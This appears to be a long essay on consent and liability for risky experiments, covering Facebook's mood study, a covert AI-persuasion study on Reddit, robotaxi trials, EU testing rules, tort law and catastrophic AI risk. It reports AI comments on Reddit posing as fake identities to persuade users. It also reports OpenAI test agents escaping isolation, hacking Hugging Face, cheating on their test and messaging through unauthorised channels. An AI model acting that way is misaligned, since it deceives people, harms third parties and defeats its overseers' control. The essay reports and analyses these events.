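For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw in their news feeds. Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, and two academic colleagues were testing whether emotions spread through written posts. Facebook's software showed one group of users fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and another group fewer that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For comparison groups, the software hid posts at random.

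Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The effect was tiny, but Facebook had so many users that it could still change a large number of posts.

The researchers wrote in the study, published in June 2014, that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. The policy did not describe an experiment on users' emotions, and Facebook did not add "research" to its list of uses for personal data until about four months after the experiment. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, the users had not authorised the experiment.

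People using Facebook fitted the definition of a human subject better than the woman crossing the road did, because the researchers deliberately altered what users saw to study them. But Facebook was a private company that paid for the work itself. Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but accepted that the company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Facebook apologised for communicating badly and set up an internal review process.

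The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended Facebook's week-long experiment on its users' moods. She argued that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw without knowing how its choices affected them, and that the experiment helped it find out. She also argued that objecting only to the experiment gives companies a reason to change their products without measuring the results. Meyer is right that the experiment was probably no more dangerous than Facebook's normal practice. But that doesn't mean users had agreed to either, and Facebook could have invited some of its many users to volunteer.

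### A covert persuasion test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had less excuse, because they could have asked the moderators of the community they studied. Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025. They wanted to measure how often the comments changed people's minds, which members mark with a symbol called a delta.

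The total was 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Some replies used a profile of the user that another AI model had compiled from earlier posts, including a guess at age, sex and politics. These replies succeeded 18 per cent of the time, the best result of any version. The AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones in a draft of the findings, according to iAfrica, and the researchers reported that no user had said they suspected AI was involved.

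Moderators of a Reddit forum wrote that the AI in an experiment on its users had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. They argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. iAfrica reports that they falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

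The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it declined to block publication, calling the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that the university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities.

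Warning each user would have spoiled the experiment, since people argue differently when they know they are talking to a machine. But the researchers could have asked the moderators without telling individual users, much as Martin and Schinzinger proposed. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions rather than on its members. A test on old discussions shows less about live persuasion, but van de Poel's first condition requires researchers to try such methods before they experiment on the public.

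### Self-driving cars in Arizona

In 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. Companies that kept a human operator in the car needed no special permit. Waymo, which began as a Google project, chose Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, for its tests.

By December 2018 some residents were slashing the tyres of Waymo's cars, throwing stones at them and waving guns. Maheshwari and Nyholm, who see the residents' position as one of domination, quote a couple called O'Polka whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit. The father did not want to become the company's "real-world mistake". His wife said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The boy was exposed to the test's risks just by being out in his own neighbourhood, while Waymo's passengers had chosen to take part.

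Waymo stayed in Chandler and in October 2020 opened a driverless service to the public, contrary to Maheshwari and Nyholm's claim that the experiment there eventually stopped.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in neighbouring Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict where she was going. Uber's designers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving.

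The operator was the main safeguard in Uber's self-driving test car, but she was looking at her phone before the crash. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but they also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The company soon settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge it. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

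The trial met few of van de Poel's conditions. Uber had weakened its means of containing the risk, the state had not reviewed the tests in advance, and pedestrians could withdraw only by staying off the roads. The trial had some democratic backing because an elected governor had welcomed the cars, but he had approved testing in general without examining Uber's safeguards.

Local people still have little power to refuse robotaxis. Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving vehicles since 2017, and the state authorises commercial driverless services under a 2025 law. In California, a state commission voted 3 to 1 in August 2023 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars had obstructed firefighters. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet after another driver had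 knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in 2024. In late 2025, after a Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat, a San Francisco supervisor called for letting county voters decide whether to allow robotaxis.

Waymo can reply that its cars protect the people whose consent it never asked for. Its researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. This is a strong argument for allowing the cars today, but nobody had this evidence when the O'Polkas complained, and Waymo could collect it only by driving among people who, like them, had not agreed to take part.

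### When European law requires consent

The European Union's AI Act requires consent for some tests of this kind. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Act exempts most testing that companies do before releasing a product, but not testing in real-world conditions. Testing in real-world conditions means a temporary trial outside the laboratory, in which a company uses a system for its intended purpose to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

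Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for testing "high-risk" systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are testing schemes that regulators supervise. High-risk systems include those that help to select job applicants, assess credit or support the police. A company must submit a plan to the national regulator, and no answer within 30 days normally counts as approval. The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the regulator and explains why. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

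The subjects' silence does not count as approval. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, the company must obtain their informed consent before they take part, record it with a date and give them a copy. It has to tell them:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part
- that they may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
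- how to ask for the reversal of a decision the system makes
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

Unlike the Nuremberg Code, Article 61 does not mention hazards, which is a strange omission for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A careful company would describe the hazards anyway, since it is hard to explain the nature of a test without doing so.

A subject who withdraws can also demand that the company immediately and permanently delete her personal data. Her withdrawal doesn't affect what the company has already done.

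The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, where a test can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the Act's preamble, which gives the same reason. For example, wanted people would be unlikely to agree to help test a system for finding them. The test and its outcome must not negatively affect the subjects, and the company must delete their data afterwards. But companies register these tests in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, so people tested without their consent may never find out and can't then check whether the test harmed them.

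The consent rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers*. An amending law, which took effect on 27 July, expanded the rules from high-risk uses such as hiring to also cover AI in products such as toys and medical devices. The same law postponed the main safety requirements for high-risk systems (Council of the European Union, 2026).

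| Rules | Date they apply |
| --- | --- |
| Consent to real-world tests | 2 August 2026 |
| Safety requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 60a, a new provision of the EU AI Act, lets each country allow road tests of cars under its own rules, which must include the consent requirement. However, the Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, which clearly covers a passenger in a test car but does not seem to cover a child in the street. If the Chandler trials took place in Europe, the O'Polkas' son would probably still have no right to refuse.

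### Why the duty ends at release

Once a company puts an AI system on the market, the testing rules no longer apply, and Article 61 doesn't require anyone to get consent from the people the system affects. Limiting the consent requirement to testing is reasonable in some respects. A company running a test hasn't yet shown that its system meets the Act's requirements, so the subjects' consent makes up for a missing safeguard. The company also chooses its subjects and can ask each of them. After release, thousands of employers might use the same hiring software on millions of applicants, and requiring consent would give each applicant a veto over how a firm recruits.

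Meeting a legal requirement on paper does not provide the experience that makes a technology less experimental. Suppose a hiring system has a fault that seriously harms one applicant in 10,000. A test on 500 people has only about a 5 per cent chance of including anyone the fault would harm. If employers then use the system on a million applicants, it will seriously harm about 100 people who, unlike the 500 in the test, had no right to refuse.

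The delay in the safety requirements makes the distinction between testing and selling harder to defend. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring system in Europe before those requirements apply, although privacy and discrimination laws still protect applicants. If it first runs a formal test on the same applicants, it needs their documented consent. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that systems on the market by then will generally have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly. A company that skips the test and sells early therefore faces fewer duties than a more cautious competitor.

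The line also does not account for tests that affect outsiders by accident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Getting each person's consent before every release would be impractical, but van de Poel's conditions don't depend on it. The AI Act already requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents. It could also require them to start small. A company might first supply its hiring software to a few employers, have an independent reviewer check the rejected applications, and expand only if the results were good. The applicants would still not have consented, but far fewer of them would be exposed before anyone found any fault in the software.

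## What the law offers people who never accepted the risk

When a pedestrian sues after a self-driving car hits her, the company can argue that she accepted the risk, a defence called assumption of risk. The company must prove that she knew about the particular danger and accepted it voluntarily, so the defence rarely defeats a bystander's claim. It matters much more for people who bought a ticket, signed a form or clicked on a set of terms.

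### What people can sign away

In 1929 a New York court applied the defence of assumption of risk against James Murphy, who had fractured his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that threw riders off their feet. Murphy had watched other people tumble before he stepped on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that he had accepted the chance of a fall, but added that the case would have been different if the danger had been obscure.

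Accepting one danger does not mean accepting another. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice after reading a notice that it makes mistakes has arguably accepted the chance of a wrong answer, but she has not accepted the chance that months of conversation will feed a delusion. Even when a court infers from a victim's conduct that she accepted a risk, many American states no longer treat this as a complete defence. The jury instead assigns her a share of the fault, so if she lost $100,000 and was 20 per cent at fault, she recovers $80,000.

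Signed waivers are harder to escape. American courts often enforce them for skiing and diving, but not everywhere or for everything. In 1963 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a Los Angeles hospital had made a patient sign before admitting him, because people who need a hospital are in no position to bargain. The same court held in 2007 that a waiver generally cannot cover gross negligence. British law goes further and bars businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by their negligence.

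Terms of service are waivers on a very large scale. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 limited its liability to a user to $100 or the amount she had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater, but acknowledged that some places do not allow such limits. A court first asks whether the user had fair notice of the terms and agreed to them. An unopened link at the foot of a page is usually not enough.

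Companies sometimes try to apply the terms a customer accepted for one product to a dispute about another. After a woman died from an allergic reaction to a meal at a Disney resort in Florida, her husband sued. In 2024 Disney argued that he had to take the case to private arbitration, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry. By O'Neill's account of consent, his agreement to the streaming terms did not cover restaurant food.

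A contract binds only the people who make it. A robotaxi passenger may have agreed to arbitration, but the company can't enforce that agreement against a pedestrian. Families are a partial exception. In California, a diver's waiver can defeat his widow's claim for his death, although she signed nothing, because the courts let a company use the same defence against her that it would have had against him.

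### Permission or payment

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the American lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting what people are entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take something must first get the owner to agree to a price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without asking but must pay what a court decides it was worth. A property rule protects a family's house from a neighbour who wants to buy it, but only a liability rule protects it from a government that wants to build a road through it. Calabresi and Melamed added that the law makes some entitlements inalienable, meaning that people can't give them up even if they want to. The claims that British consumers cannot sign away are an example.

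Informed consent in medicine works as a property rule, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and can't just pay a fee instead. Accidents mostly fall under a liability rule, which requires compensation for harm but not permission beforehand. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that under a property rule, a driver would have to find everyone he might run over and buy the right to injure them. They also worried about owners who hold out for more money, much as Hansson worried about giving everyone near a dam a veto.

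In a 1970 New York case, the court had to choose between stopping a nuisance and making the company pay for it. Oscar Boomer and his neighbours lived near a cement works that covered their land in dust and shook their houses. The court agreed that this was a nuisance, and under its earlier practice it would have ordered the company to stop. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court let the company continue if it paid them that sum. One judge dissented, objecting that this licensed a continuing wrong.

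Boomer was suffering actual damage, and people who have only been put at risk usually get less. Courts seldom stop an activity in advance unless serious harm is very likely, and they usually award nothing for a danger that passed. Like the rancher beside the launch pad, people near a chemical works generally can't forbid the activity and have no claim until it harms them. The same is broadly true of anyone an AI system might harm.

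The operator therefore decides whether to run the risk, subject to any regulations, and the law offers compensation to people who are harmed. This can also prevent harm, since an operator that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. How much it protects people depends on which accidents the operator must pay for and whether it has the money.

### Liability with and without fault

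Most accident claims depend on negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would do $50 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If a $20,000 valve would prevent the leak, a company that doesn't fit one is negligent. If the only effective precaution costs $200,000 a year, the company may reasonably do without it, and its neighbours then bear the loss from any leak.

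Negligence law therefore leaves residual risk with the people exposed to it. Strict liability moves the cost to whoever created the danger, however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and the second *Restatement of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of the law, lists six factors for identifying them:

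- a high degree of risk of some harm
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to remove the risk by taking reasonable care
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- how unsuitable it is for the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A court weighs the factors together. The third *Restatement* keeps two conditions. The activity must be uncommon, and it must pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care.

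Weil, an American law professor, thinks the development of the most advanced AI systems belongs in the same category as blasting. Whether it does depends on how a court describes the activity. More than a billion people use AI, so using a chatbot is common, but only a few companies train models that can break into computer networks and test them with reduced safeguards. The third factor is awkward for plaintiffs, because the more convincingly they argue that a competent company would have prevented an accident, the more their case looks like ordinary negligence.

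The Liability Convention, a 1972 treaty, makes a state that launches a space object liable for damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, with no need to prove fault and no cap on the amount. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the Convention and other rules of law, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. Only states can bring claims under the Convention, so an injured person can't bring one herself. The Convention also doesn't cover damage to the launching state's own citizens, so an American hit by an American rocket has to rely on American law.

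Nuclear power received more protection from its victims' claims than either blasting or spaceflight. Private insurers would not cover a severe reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for one accident to $560 million. The limit is now about $16 billion. Each large plant carries $500 million of insurance, and if the damages exceed that, every operator in the country has to contribute to a common fund. In return for the limit, operators give up most of their defences when regulators class an accident as extraordinary, so victims don't have to prove fault.

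| Rule | Must the victim prove fault? | Who pays | Legal limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Yes | The careless person or company | Usually none |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | No | Whoever carries on the activity | Usually none |
| Liability Convention, damage on the ground | No | The launching state | None |
| Price-Anderson Act, extraordinary accidents | No | Insurers, then all reactor operators | About $16 billion |

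The Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson cap in 1978, reasoning partly that a guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for the right to sue a company that might not be able to pay. That may well be true, but the cap also limits the legal rights of a plant's neighbours much as a waiver limits a skier's, even though the neighbours never agreed to it. If an accident cost $100 billion, they could count on about 16 cents for each dollar they lost. Congress promised to consider further help but could decline to give it.

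### When the harm is larger than the company

Even without a legal cap, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs an AI system that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected cost is only $500,000. If the damage occurred, the victims would recover half a cent on the dollar. A $10 million safeguard that removed the danger would therefore cost the shareholders far more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $100 million in expected harm.

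Something like this has already happened with nuclear power. Japan puts no cap on a reactor operator's liability, but compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has come to more than ten trillion yen, and the operator, Tepco, needed public money to pay it. An AI disaster could be worse, because it might kill the people with claims. If nobody survived, the company would owe nothing in practice, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to prevent the worst outcome.

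In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes charging companies for the risk of such disasters before they happen, through punitive damages in cases where a company's AI has caused a smaller harm that the company can pay for.

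Suppose the same system also has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs $100 million. If the disaster happened, the company would fall $9.95 trillion short of paying for it. Because the disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, the expected shortfall is $99.5 million. A court could make the company bear that expected cost by adding $9.95 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. The company's total expected liability would then be $101 million, which equals the total expected harm, and the $10 million safeguard would be worth buying.

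The calculation assumes that the company can't prevent the smaller accident without also reducing the larger danger. If it found a patch that halved the chance of the $100 million accident but not of the disaster, it would save about $50 million in expected payments while preventing only $500,000 of expected harm. A commenter raised this problem on Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and Weil agreed that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warning shots without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That is the right condition, but a jury would have to apply it using contested evidence about how AI systems fail.

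The jury would also need an estimate of the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The award rises in proportion to that estimate, and early estimates can be badly wrong, as NASA's were for the shuttle. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is nearly 100 times the compensation. A statute that set out the calculation would give companies fair warning but might not satisfy the Court.

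Even if these problems were solved, a catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first. To address this, Weil relies partly on compulsory insurance. The required cover would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurers would then have to examine the risk before anyone was harmed. But insurers can also go bankrupt, and none could cover a $10 trillion loss.

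Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. His proposal would make companies more careful without requiring a regulator to know which precautions work. For a disaster that gives no warning, though, van der Merwe and his colleagues have the better case, because only a rule that applies in advance can stop it. Weil's proposal is also still a liability rule, so a company willing to pay could impose the risk on people who would have refused it at any price.

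### What governments owe the people exposed

Human rights law gives people a claim against their own government when it lets somebody endanger them. In April 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried part of the slum below, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned of the danger in a report two years earlier, and the authorities had taken no effective action.

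In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life after an explosion at a rubbish tip killed people living beside it. Turkey had argued that Öneryıldız broke the law by settling there, a defence that resembled assumption of risk. The court found that officials had not shown that they told residents about the explosion risk, and that telling them would not have been enough without practical measures to protect them. Under American launch law, informing passengers of the risk is enough, which is easier to defend because a space tourist can avoid the danger more easily than a slum resident can.

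*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) extended these duties to a case in which nobody could prove an injury. A father and son lived near a gold works that used cyanide, and in January 2000 its dam broke and released a large volume of poisoned water. They could not show that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma, so a negligence claim would have failed, and the court awarded them no damages. It still found that Romania had violated their right to respect for private and family life, because the authorities had not properly assessed the risks or told the public what earlier studies had found.

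*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that similar duties require governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious and irreversible harm. The paper holds that this has become a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to act on a threat even when nobody knows how likely it is.

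The argument is weakest on how much a government must know before the duty begins. Turkey had an expert report about one particular tip, but AI researchers disagree about whether their field could cause extinction at all. Druzin and colleagues also accept that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is in dispute. Their argument gets a little support from a 2024 ruling, in which the European Court found that Switzerland had breached the rights of a group of older women by doing too little about climate change. The ruling shows that a danger need not be local to trigger a state's duties, but the court relied on a scientific consensus that does not exist for AI.

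Enforcement is also difficult because the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, is outside the European Court's jurisdiction. Even where the argument succeeds, the government must regulate but has a good deal of choice about how, and nobody gains a right to veto the technology.

### Europe's new product rules

A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the European market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that this is excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. Bystanders have the same rights as customers, and the maker can't exclude its liability through terms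 of service or any other contract.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant who loses a job because of faulty hiring software will have to use other laws. Only individuals can claim, and free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A company may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states can remove this defence, but where it applies, the people harmed bear the loss themselves.

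### The state suits over ChatGPT

American states are asking courts for more than compensation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four for deceptive or unfair trade practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

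Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

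The states' claims are allegations. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

If the states can prove that OpenAI misled people about known dangers, the company will have trouble arguing that users accepted those dangers. The states also allege that ChatGPT has helped users plan violent attacks, and some of the alleged victims may never have used it or agreed to OpenAI's terms.

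Some of the demands go beyond chatbots. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models' aims agree with human values. Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Both would protect the public from risks that OpenAI creates before it releases anything.

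### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Without any human telling them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and were largely trying to cheat on their test. They shared discoveries through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, and obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

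Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators who spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, confirmed part of this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their work is good evidence of what the agents did that week but much weaker evidence of whether the company had been careless beforehand.

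California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

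OpenAI's account supports Bonta on one point. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The two sides conflict over how OpenAI learned of the attack. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, days later. OpenAI says in its August account that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it traced the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced an attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, which fits OpenAI's version better.

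OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other companies have the same problem, that might be a reason to regulate all of them, but it does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

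The European Directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face even if it had been in force. Hugging Face is a company, and the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. Weil's proposal fits the incident better, because the harm was small enough for OpenAI to pay for and the same weaknesses might one day allow far worse harm.

California is instead asking the court to treat OpenAI's practices as a public nuisance, order the company to change them and make it give up any profits from them. It also seeks fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting each of eighty losses of control as one violation would cost OpenAI $200,000, while counting each of a million misled users would cost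 it $2.5 billion.

A property rule normally protects computers. Breaking into one is a crime, even if the intruder offers to pay for the damage. But the main American law against hacking applies to people who act intentionally, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to break in, Hugging Face may have only a claim for its losses. An order against unsafe testing would restore some of the stronger protection. However, the state would hold the power to refuse, and it could settle the case without asking the people whose names, birth dates and addresses it says the agents reached.

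## The argument that AI developers may not risk catastrophe without consent

A court can order compensation after an accident, but not after a catastrophe that has killed everyone with a claim. Some critics of the leading AI companies therefore argue that it is wrong to create such a risk unless the people exposed to it agree.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would refuse, but the driver asked them first. Häggström writes that OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a future model might endanger.

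The argument has four premises:

1. Developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, carries a serious chance of killing a very large number of people.
2. Nobody may expose people to such a chance without their consent or an equally strong justification.
3. The people exposed have not consented.
4. No equally strong justification exists.

If all four are true, the companies should stop until they have either consent or a justification.

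### How likely a catastrophe is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed with him. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He was worried about these future systems, not the models Anthropic already sells.

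Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can yet check against a record, because AI has never caused a mass death. NASA's analysts had test records for many of the shuttle's valves and seals, and their early estimates were still badly wrong. Nobody has comparable records for the parts of a superintelligence, though a well-informed person's judgement still has some value.

Other estimates vary widely. The philosopher Émile Torres cites two writers who both think superintelligence could end humanity but give very different odds. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lower figure from a forecasting tournament.

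| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | About 10% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Superintelligence kills everyone | More than 95% |
| Typical researcher in the 2022 survey | AI causes extinction or something similarly severe | 5% |
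| Tournament forecasters | AI causes human extinction this century | About 3% |

The typical answer in the 2022 survey rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers.

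Saeri and colleagues also ran the most detailed recent study. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk by the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Among the five most severe risks, they gave the highest figure, 21.5 per cent, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and self-replication. Even with practical precautions in place, they put five of the risks above 10 per cent.

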